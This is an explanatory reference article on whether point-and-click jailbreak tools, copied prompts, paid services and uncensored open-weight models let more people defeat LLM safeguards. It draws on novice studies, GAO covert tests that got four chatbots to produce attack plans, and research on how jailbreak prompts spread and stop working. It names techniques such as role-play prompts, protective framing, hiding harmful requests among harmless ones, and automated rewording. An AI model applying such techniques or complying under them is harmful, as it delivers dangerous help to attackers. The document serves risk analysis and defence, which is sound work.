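# Do point-and-click jailbreak tools change who can defeat AI model safeguards?

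## What does a jailbreak tool do for the person who uses it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn can help a person write malicious software or plan a fraud. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep models from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse, filtering input and output, monitoring use, and acting against accounts. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Nobody has managed to rule jailbreaks out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

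A packaged tool is software or a service that applies jailbreaks through a simple interface, so the user doesn't need to know how the jailbreaks work. The worry is that people can now do with a click what used to take skill. How far that is true depends on how much of the work of misuse the tool does and how many of its users would have managed without it.

### The safeguards a user has to get past

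Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is reached through a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can intervene at several points. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a full set of safeguards for a hypothetical company. Identity checks at sign-up make it hard for a banned user to return. A filter, itself a small AI system, checks each request and rejects harmful ones. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests. A second filter checks the answer alongside the question before the user sees anything. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The company also pays for newly found jailbreaks and retrains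 its filters and model on them, every 24 hours in this idealised version.

Real deployments look much like this. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, refusal training is the first line of defence but is not robust enough alone, and separate monitors on input and output are now standard for the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra adds that the model can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single mechanism is perfect, but that together such layers make misuse very difficult. The company had just released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number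 of trusted partners for defensive security work.

With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download them, alter them and run the result on their own machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. The developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The download does not include the filters that ran around the model, though the user can choose to install some. It does include whatever safeguards the developer built into the parameters, chiefly refusal training, but a user can undo that with further training. Removing harmful material from the training data prevents malicious retraining about ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, but copies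 survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

Jailbreaks also vary in how much they unlock. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic judged this a minor jailbreak, because much weaker models could find the same flaws. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one harmful behaviour, is worse. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines "most" as more than three quarters. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak is a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no safeguards. Universal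 jailbreaks are the most valuable kind to a toolmaker, because customers will make requests that the toolmaker never saw.

### Five tasks

Getting a request past the safeguards is only part of misusing a hosted model. The person has to find a jailbreak technique, apply it, judge whether the answer is right, keep access to the account, and act on the answer.

Finding a jailbreak technique can take months of specialist work, or none if somebody has already published one. Applying it means fitting a request to the technique and trying again after refusals. In a draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic scores the two steps separately, finding as "discoverability" and applying as part of "ease of weaponization". Both steps draw on jailbreak skill, the ability to get a model past its safeguards.

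Judging a jailbroken model's answer takes subject knowledge, meaning knowledge of the harmful task itself, such as biology or hacking. A model that has stopped refusing can still be wrong, and a person who could not have written the answer may not be able to tell. Anthropic's framework gives a lower score to a jailbreak that yields many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. The framework rates jailbreak skill and subject knowledge separately, so a jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other.

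A person can have subject knowledge without jailbreak skill, or the reverse. A seasoned malware author may be hopeless at jailbreaking, and a hobbyist who jailbreaks every new model may know no chemistry. The word "novice" tends to obscure this difference because researchers use it for both kinds of people. Clymer and colleagues use it for someone who lacks subject knowledge, with little or no experience in the domain of the harm and less than $30,000 to spend. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, uses it for someone who lacks jailbreak skill. That person wants a working jailbreak quickly, and the study models them as picking ready-made prompts at random in proportion to their popularity. In the rest of this section, a novice is a person without jailbreak skill, whatever else they know.

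A jailbreak that works may still get the user banned soon afterwards, a nuisance that discussions of jailbreaks often skip. Clymer and colleagues think bans matter enough to test separately. Their red team, the people who attack the system with permission to find its weaknesses, keep their accounts during the main test but take a time penalty whenever the developer would have banned them. Another team measures how long it takes to regain access. Criminals can also use someone else's account. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes intruders who ran attacks for roughly three weeks on an access key they had stolen from a victim.

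Users once had to act on a model's answers themselves, but in hacking the AI increasingly does this for them. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A jailbreak tool only gives the user access to the model abilities that save this work.

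### Four kinds of packaging

The simplest tool is a prompt to copy and paste, with a blank for the user's request. GAO gives the example of "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character that can do anything. Developers have since changed their systems to block it, although role-play can still work when combined with other techniques. Users who copy a prompt don't have to search for a technique, but they put their own accounts at risk and have to notice when the prompt stops working and find another.

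A red-teaming program with a graphical interface does more. People build these programs for legitimate testing, and some are meant for non-specialists. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) includes a testing site for general audiences, where a visitor types a request into a chat window, applies one of several built-in adversarial changes to it, and compares the replies of two anonymous models. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) turns an operator's objective into a running attack and helps select the strategy. Programs can also automate the search for a working attack. In the method that GAO describes, AI systems reword a request, check how well the new wording worked, and repeat until a version gets through. FAR.AI's testers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and used software to recombine them into a vast range of attacks. An automated check can detect that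 a model complied without establishing whether its instructions would work, which takes subject knowledge.

Paid services pass a customer's requests to someone else's model in a form meant to get past its safeguards. In February 2026, Google reported on an underground service that was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The buyer does not need an account with the model's developer, because the seller holds the accounts and has to replace them. Replacing accounts is becoming automated. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes threat actors using professional-grade intermediary software and automated sign-up to get anonymous premium access, cycling through accounts and free trials.

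The last kind is the uncensored model, an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses. The user has no safeguard left to defeat, and no provider can close their account. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on a home computer. Earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had found 11,598 by a different method, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average (the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million downloads), and the number of downloads is not the number of users.

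Making an uncensored model used to require a working knowledge of the model's internals, but a program released in November 2025 reduced the job to a single command. According to Garcia and colleagues, output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Some of the new producers would surely have started anyway, but it is hard to attribute such a sudden jump to the general trend. In at least one case, then, a packaged tool seems to have increased the number of people who make uncensored models. This is weaker evidence about people who want to do harm with those models.

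| Packaging | Finding a technique | Applying it | Judging the answer | Keeping access | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to copy and paste | Mostly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Red-teaming program | Yes | Yes | Only whether the model complied | No | No |
| Paid service | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, while the seller's accounts last | No |
| Uncensored model | Not needed | Not needed | No | Not needed | Only in some hacking programs built on one |

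Packaged tools mostly replace jailbreak skill. Paid services and uncensored models also remove the problem of access. With all four, the user still has to supply the subject knowledge.

### Counting the people a tool adds

To say that a tool "widens the set" of people who defeat safeguards is to say that some people succeed with it who would have failed without it. A line of accounting, devised for this reference and not taken from the literature, makes the claim easier to handle:

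added successes = W × a × (p1 − p0)

W is the number of people who want the harmful output, and a is the share of them who adopt the tool. The adopters' chance of getting the output is p0 without the tool and p1 with it. Both probabilities cover only getting past the safeguards, not whether the person can use the output.

Suppose that 10,000 people want the output and that 10% of them adopt the tool, which makes 1,000 adopters. All the numbers are invented.

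| Safeguards | p0 | p1 | Successes if nobody has the tool | People the tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.95 | 8,000 | 150 |
| Middling | 0.05 | 0.60 | 500 | 550 |
| Strong | 0.001 | 0.002 | 10 | 1 |

The tool matters most against safeguards of medium strength. Nearly everybody gets through weak ones anyway, so p1 can't be much higher than p0. Against strong ones, most people fail even with the tool. Ratios are misleading here because the tool doubles its users' chances against the strong safeguards but gets only one more person through. Real models' safeguards do vary in strength, since FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

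p0 is easy to get wrong because it has to be the chance that the people who actually adopt the tool would succeed without it, and they may not be typical. If the adopters in the middling case were mostly practised jailbreakers who would have succeeded half the time anyway, the tool would add 100 people instead of 550.

The share who adopt a jailbreak tool is just as uncertain, though ease of use probably raises it. Garcia and colleagues found that new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth picked up before the one-command program multiplied the supply of models, while installing a model was getting much easier. These figures count software projects, not people with bad intentions. An AI classifier marked a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious, but no human checked its labels.

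The closest published model to this accounting is the "uplift model" of Clymer and colleagues, which uses time instead of probabilities. They assume that a novice (a person without subject knowledge) needs the same answers from the model with or without safeguards, and that safeguards add the time it takes to evade them. They then compare the total with the time such people are willing to spend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 answers at ten a day, and that safeguards add 60 days of hunting for jailbreaks. A tool that cuts the hunt to five days shortens the project from 70 days to 15. Someone willing to spend a month can now finish instead of giving up, while someone willing to spend 100 days would have finished anyway and only saves 55 days. Whether the tool increases the number of people who finish therefore depends on how long its users were willing to spend.

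A tool can let the same people make more attempts without increasing the number of people who succeed. If 100 skilled users who always succeed get a tool that lets each send ten times as many harmful requests, p0 and p1 are both 1, so the formula gives zero even though harmful output has grown tenfold. A developer who counts successful jailbreaks, rather than the people behind them, could not tell this increase from one caused by 900 newcomers.

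## How easily do people get past safeguards without a tool?

How many more people a tool can help get past the safeguards depends first on p0, the chance that someone gets past them without a tool. A novice here is a person without jailbreak skill.

The most direct way to measure p0 is to give novices a harmful request and count how many get a model to answer it. Yu and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *Don't Listen To Me*, with a model that is now several generations old. Other evidence is less direct and comes from researchers imitating novices, government investigators posing as novices, and specialists timing their own attempts.

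### Novices against GPT-3.5

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. All of them had used ChatGPT, and nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25. Each participant rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers counted anyone who chose 5 or less as a novice and everyone else as an expert, and balanced the sample so that each group had 46 people. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half wrote theirs alone.

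Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card. The researchers then graded the replies by hand on a four-step scale, from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer).

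The experts were more likely than the novices to reach a 2 or a 3, and they tended to succeed several times with different approaches, while some novices got only refusals. Part of the gap probably comes from how people began. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by typing in the harmful request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew.

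But novices who kept going did surprisingly well. They invented their own disguises, which were more varied than the experts', possibly because they knew fewer examples. One type of disguise presented the request as a way to protect people, and every participant who tried it got at least one detailed answer. So a novice could get past GPT-3.5's safeguards with an improvised disguise, and p0 was well above zero.

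It is harder to say how far above. The "experts" in this study were people who rated themselves at least 6 out of 10, and few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so the comparison is between beginners and keen amateurs. The task also needed no subject knowledge, since anybody can tell whether a fake news story is believable. And the participants knew from the start that jailbreaks exist. Afterwards, 33 of the 92 said they were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated like this. People who don't know that something is possible are unlikely to try it, so p0 could be lower among everyone who might want harmful output than among people who came to a laboratory to jailbreak a chatbot.

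Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116, against a threshold of 0.1). Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people don't depend on AI help to jailbreak a model. That is plausible, but with only 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A follow-up experiment gives more reason to think that software helps. The researchers took 766 failed attempts from the study, about eight per participant, and had a program reword each one repeatedly while another model scored the replies. Within 100 rounds, the program turned 729 of them, or 95%, into successes. The program clearly did better than the participants per attempt, but it may not have done better per person, because someone who failed eight times and then succeeded without the program still contributed eight failures.

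### Researchers in the novice's place

Two papers from 2025 suggest that ordinary users can jailbreak much newer models. In both, researchers did the jailbreaking.

In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) noticed in real chat logs that people often work through a task in steps, and often in languages other than English. Their method combines both habits and keeps the most useful replies. They tested it on GPT-4o and two open-weight models, using four standard collections of harmful requests.

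They measured the results in two ways. One was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards. The other was a measure of their own called HarmScore, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise combines two marks between 0 and 1:

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

Actionability is whether the reply gives clear steps to follow, and informativeness is whether it contains relevant detail. A reply that gets 0.9 for actionability and 0.4 for informativeness scores 0.6, and one with clear steps but no relevant content scores 0. The researchers chose these two qualities after asking 20 people to rate 160 variants of ten sample answers, because the two best predicted how harmful the raters thought an answer was. The raters only judged existing answers and did not try to jailbreak anything.

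On average, adding Speak Easy raised HarmScore by 0.426 and the attack success rate by 0.319, which means that about 32 more requests in every hundred succeeded. That average success rate is a poor guide to what novices can do because it includes tests that combined Speak Easy with technical attacks few novices could run. The result for GPT-4o is a better guide. Asking directly worked for 9.2% of requests, and Speak Easy raised this to 55.5%.

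Even here, software did much of the novice's work. The researchers automated the whole procedure and used two models, each trained on 27,000 examples, to choose the best replies. A real user would have to choose the replies and do all the bookkeeping unaided. The 55.5% figure is therefore closer to p1 than to p0.

The 9.2% may be more informative about p0, since about one harmful request in eleven got through with no jailbreak. HarmScore also gives more weight to relevance than to correctness, so a fluent but wrong answer can score well.

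In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that everyday users can defeat safeguards with clever wording alone. They base this on a survey of known techniques and their own case studies on popular text and image models. They set aside attacks that rely on encoding and focused on those they thought a lay person could manage. One of these, which hides a harmful request among harmless ones, worked very often.

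But the researchers had read the literature, and they tried several mixtures of harmless and harmful sentences before settling on the most successful. Their case studies support the idea that anyone can apply certain jailbreaks once somebody has written them down, but don't show how many people could think of one. Mustafa and colleagues also report that some popular jailbreaks have stopped working. The most recent models refuse people who pose as experts, and developers have done a lot to counter fictional role-play, though it still sometimes succeeds. A novice who relies on half-remembered advice may therefore do worse than the paper's title suggests.

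### Four covert tests

Government investigators have since tried the same thing on live products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four covert tests the agency ran in spring 2026, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators sought a plan for a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device in two tests and a plan for an attack on the electrical grid in the other two. All four platforms produced information that the agency judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

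The testers were professional investigators. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, that they posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They used individual accounts, which were free at first, and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They had agreed to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result.

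Investigators using a persona look different to the company but still have their own knowledge, so the tests, like the academic studies, used skilled people to stand in for unskilled ones. The tests were more realistic than the studies in one way, because the investigators faced the companies' full defences, including the risk of losing their accounts.

According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the nonprofit MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adjusting their follow-ups to each reply, and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques. This slightly weakens the idea that novices mainly lack a good prompt to copy. But developers can read the same published prompts and prepare for them, so a tool that its maker keeps up to date may not fail in the same way.

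Four successes in four tests is limited evidence. If the investigators had a 47% chance on each platform, they would succeed on all four only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Their real chance was probably higher, assuming the platforms were about equally hard to beat. So 47% is a rough lower limit for trained investigators with plenty of time. The tests set no lower limit for novices, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

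The tests also give no basis for ranking the products. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform once, assigned the scenarios at random, and did not disclose which platform gave which result.

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, but did not build or attack anything. They called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, which is a weaker claim than that the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions two errors they found. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. None of the information was new, according to GAO, but the platforms assembled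 it in hours instead of weeks or months.

In response, Google said that the agency had tested earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of under 1%, yet the test still ended with a usable plan. A person can succeed by combining many acceptable answers with a few unacceptable ones, even when the safeguards work on nearly every individual reply. Attack success rates from automated tests can therefore understate p0 for anyone patient enough to hold a long conversation.

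The safeguards reacted in every test by refusing, removing content or suspending an account. One company suspended the investigators' account only after the test had ended. That is too late to stop somebody who wants a single plan, but a suspension could seriously hinder a project that needs weeks of answers.

### How long experts need

The best evidence that some safeguards keep novices out comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its red team looks for universal (reusable) jailbreaks and has worked with most of the leading developers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, compares two models released six months apart. The team took about ten minutes to break the earlier model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break the later one.

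Davies credits this improvement to developers' work on safeguards, such as separate filters around the model and extra training against jailbreaks. General progress in AI seems to have contributed much less. In a jailbreaking competition that the Institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

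The Institute has still got past the safeguards of every model it has tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government's release on the Institute's first public trends report, likewise says that safeguards are improving, that every tested system can still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varies across companies.

The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary widely with the type of harm. Davies describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated their defences on a narrow set of biology requests, so a model can look very secure in its developer's documentation while people post toxic output from it on social media on the day of release. Across providers, jailbreaking took from about 30 minutes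 to about five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

These are hours of work by full-time specialists, and Davies calls time a rough measure. Estimating p0 for a novice from them takes some guesswork. Suppose a novice takes ten times as long as the Institute's team and gives up after ten hours (both numbers are invented), and is equally likely to break through in each hour of trying. The chance of success is then 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time the novice spends and T is the average time the novice would need.

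| Expert time | Average time for the novice | Novice's chance within ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | Over 99% |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 86% |
| 5 hours | 50 hours | 18% |
| 7 hours | 70 hours | 13% |

On these assumptions, safeguards that take an expert ten minutes to defeat stop almost no determined novices, while those that take an expert five hours stop about four in five. The bottom two rows probably overstate how often novices succeed, because the formula assumes that anyone will get through given enough hours, whereas some attacks depend on ideas that a novice might never have.

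In the top row, the team got past the earlier model's safeguards so quickly because it already knew of a public attack. A novice who had heard of the same attack might have needed little more than ten minutes, but one who hadn't might have needed days.

The time experts need to beat safeguards can also fall again. Davies expected attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improved. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Specialists developed it, so it doesn't raise p0 for novices, but it shows that software can do some of the work that made those safeguards hard to beat.

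### Where novices already get through

For most kinds of harmful content, a patient novice can probably succeed without a tool. The evidence is clearest for fake news, because real novices got a model to write it, though that model was GPT-3.5. For newer models, the argument is based on two findings. The Institute's team needed ten minutes to get past safeguards outside biology, and some harmful requests succeed without any jailbreak. A tool for such content mainly saves time, but it might also help some people who would otherwise give up after a few refusals, as novices who start by asking outright may well do.

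For planning a conventional attack, p0 is harder to estimate. The investigators' four successes show that the safeguards of spring 2026 did not stop a skilled and persistent person. A real novice's chance was presumably lower, but nobody in those tests was a real novice. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, but it does not say whether they had to get past any safeguards. A middling p0 seems the most reasonable guess, and a working tool adds the most people when p0 is in that range.

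Novices are most likely to fail when they seek help with biological misuse from the best-defended hosted models. Specialists needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for those safeguards, and none of the studies above shows a novice finding one.

A person who fails to get past one model's safeguards can try another model. With the invented figures in the table, somebody with an 18% chance against the strongest provider has an 86% chance against the weakest. The relevant p0 is therefore the one for the least protected model that is good enough for the task. Almost any model can write a fake news story, so strong safeguards on one model keep few people from getting one. When only the most capable models can help with a task, a novice has fewer alternatives, so the safeguards on those models matter a great deal.

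## How do jailbreaks spread from the people who find them to the people who copy them?

A novice (someone without jailbreak skill) who can't invent a jailbreak can still copy a prompt from a web page. This is the oldest form of packaging, and it requires only a browser. It can raise the novice's chance of success well above p0, the chance without help, if somebody has published a technique, the novice finds it, and it still works.

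### Who wrote the prompts

The first large measurement, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers roughly the first year of ChatGPT. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags that users had given their own posts.

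Most accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 of 803, posted only one, and people often argued in the comments about whether it worked. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. If none of their prompts overlap, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the prompts. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

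The 131 "jailbreak communities" for which the study is often cited are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger clusters. Shen and colleagues suspect that people copied and modified the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. That is plausible, though a cluster that lasts longer also has more time to gain variants.

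Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster of Discord prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because its users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms, where developers might notice them.

From September 2023, the websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues attribute the shift to sites where users could publish a prompt and a model together, ready to use, while people increasingly used the forums to advertise them. Visitors to these pages didn't have to copy anything. Ordinary prompt sharing had therefore already produced a forerunner of packaged tools, including the services that criminals now sell.

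Reddit's main jailbreaking forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data. By spring 2025 it had about 141,000, according to *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025).

### What copying achieved in 2023

Shen and colleagues also measured how well the prompts worked. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and tried each combination five times on each of six models. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was not enough. For GPT-3.5, how much a copied prompt helped depended on the request.

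| Type of request | Asked directly | With an average copied prompt | With the best copied prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

For illegal activity, a novice who pasted in a random jailbreak prompt was about ten times as successful as one who asked directly. For political lobbying, the average jailbreak prompt was slightly less successful than asking directly, because GPT-3.5 already answered such requests and some of the prompts told it to play an unrelated role. The average over all subjects hides this difference, so it is a poor measure of how much novices gain by copying.

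Success depended heavily on which prompt someone copied. On Google's PaLM 2, direct questions succeeded 52.8% of the time, an average copied prompt 55.5%, and the best one 91.0%. Of 129 obscure prompts that the researchers sampled from the smaller clusters, 16 worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, but a novice would have had to try many bad ones to find them.

*MasterKey*, another 2023 study, reports much lower success rates for 85 existing jailbreak prompts: 21.12% on GPT-3.5, 0.4% on Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The two studies used different prompts and questions, which could explain much of the gap. Shen and colleagues also reached PaLM 2 through a programming interface, whereas Bard and Bing Chat were finished products that may have had extra filters. Most people were writing jailbreaks for ChatGPT. On the largest prompt website in Shen and colleagues' data, 90% of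 the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5, so anyone trying to jailbreak another company's chatbot had far less to copy.

### How long a published technique lasts

One of the most effective prompts in *Do Anything Now* had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole time. Shen and colleagues ran the same tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 to see whether prompts kept working over time. Prompts from the main clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

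OpenAI seems to have achieved this by blocking the prompts themselves. When the researchers asked the same questions directly, all three versions of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the time, so the model had not become more cautious in general. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked prompts.

This kind of block works well against people who paste in a prompt word for word, but less well against anyone who changes it. When the researchers used software to reword the blocked prompts, the average success rate recovered to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt reached 85.7%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to do better than the original. In November 2023, a novice who could only paste saved prompts would have been stuck, but a program that reworded them might have helped.

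Some techniques have lasted longer. Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried. When they reported it, several companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

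This is good evidence that some developers were slow to react to a public technique. It is weaker evidence about what a copier could do, because Fire and colleagues do not name the models or give success rates, and their most impressive result is for the version they had improved themselves.

A technique that works on one model may fail on another. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 techniques from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Success on one model carried over to others only to a limited extent, and psychological manipulation worked much better than technical exploits.

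Someone who tries two or three prompts by hand may therefore find none that works on a given model, whereas software can try a whole collection. If each technique independently had a 2% chance of working (an invented figure), someone who tried three would have about a 6% chance of at least one success, and someone who tried 50 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). In practice, techniques resemble each other and tend to fail together, so 64% is too high, but a program that runs through a long list would still have a real advantage over someone patiently copying prompts by hand.

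Measurements from 2026 mostly suggest that exact jailbreak wordings now stop working sooner. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published methods on 12 models from the GPT and Llama families and found lower success rates on newer models, especially within the same family. In GAO's covert tests that spring, prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT frequently refused well-known jailbreak phrases between March and May.

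But Hussain then kept the general strategies that had worked in a pilot and wrote new prompts around them, and 40 of the 55 got substantive help with surveillance tasks. A strategy can evidently keep working after the well-known prompts that used it stop working. Plain requests for other surveillance tasks also succeeded in 33 of 55 cases, so a jailbreak was unnecessary for much of this material. The two sets covered different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the jailbreaks added.

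A model update may also disable a copied prompt that nobody set out to block, because even models trained in the same way have different weak points, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates.

How long a jailbreak keeps working matters most to the people who get it last. Suppose a jailbreak takes 23 days to get from a forum to a website, as in 2023. If the developer blocks it after 30 days (an invented figure), visitors to the website have one week to use it. If the developer takes seven months, they have about six months. A developer that retrained its filters on new jailbreaks every day, as in the idealised safety case described earlier, would leave visitors almost no time to use the techniques it knew about.

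### Have ordinary users reached a limit?

If published techniques stop working quickly, people who copy them depend on a steady supply of new ones. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) think ordinary users can't provide it. For *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, they assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public collections and analysed 103,981 of them. Some came from general chatbot users, and others from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a site where people shared their wildest chats.

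They measured complexity in a dozen ways, including the length of a message, the variety of its vocabulary, how far a computer could compress it, and how well a small language model could predict it. To compare jailbreaks with normal conversations, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = P(jailbreak message scores higher) − P(jailbreak message scores lower)

Here P is the probability for a random pair of messages, one of each kind. A δ of 0 means that neither kind tends to score higher, and the researchers treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Only three of their 36 comparisons fell outside that range. The largest difference was in length, with a δ of 0.20, which means that the jailbreak message is longer in about 60% of pairs, ignoring ties.

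Users' messages also stayed about as complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that users don't get past a certain level of complexity, and that human ingenuity limits how far jailbreaking can develop.

The data don't really support this. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated toxicity score for the user's side exceeded 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's side did too. This rule counts a crude sexual request with no technique behind it as a jailbreak, but treats a polite, well-disguised request for instructions to make a weapon as normal conversation. Good disguises remove the language that a toxicity filter detects, so the rule probably leaves out many of the cleverest attempts.

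A prompt's complexity is also a poor measure of ingenuity, because someone may have spent weeks finding a short prompt or seconds pasting a long one. Users had little reason to write complex prompts if simple ones worked, so a stable level of complexity could reflect what they needed rather than the most they could do.

Creo and colleagues also argue for a limit on the grounds that complexity doesn't follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are unusually common. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they compared it with have no upper limit either. The lack of a power law suggests that extremely complex messages are rarer, but it isn't evidence of a limit.

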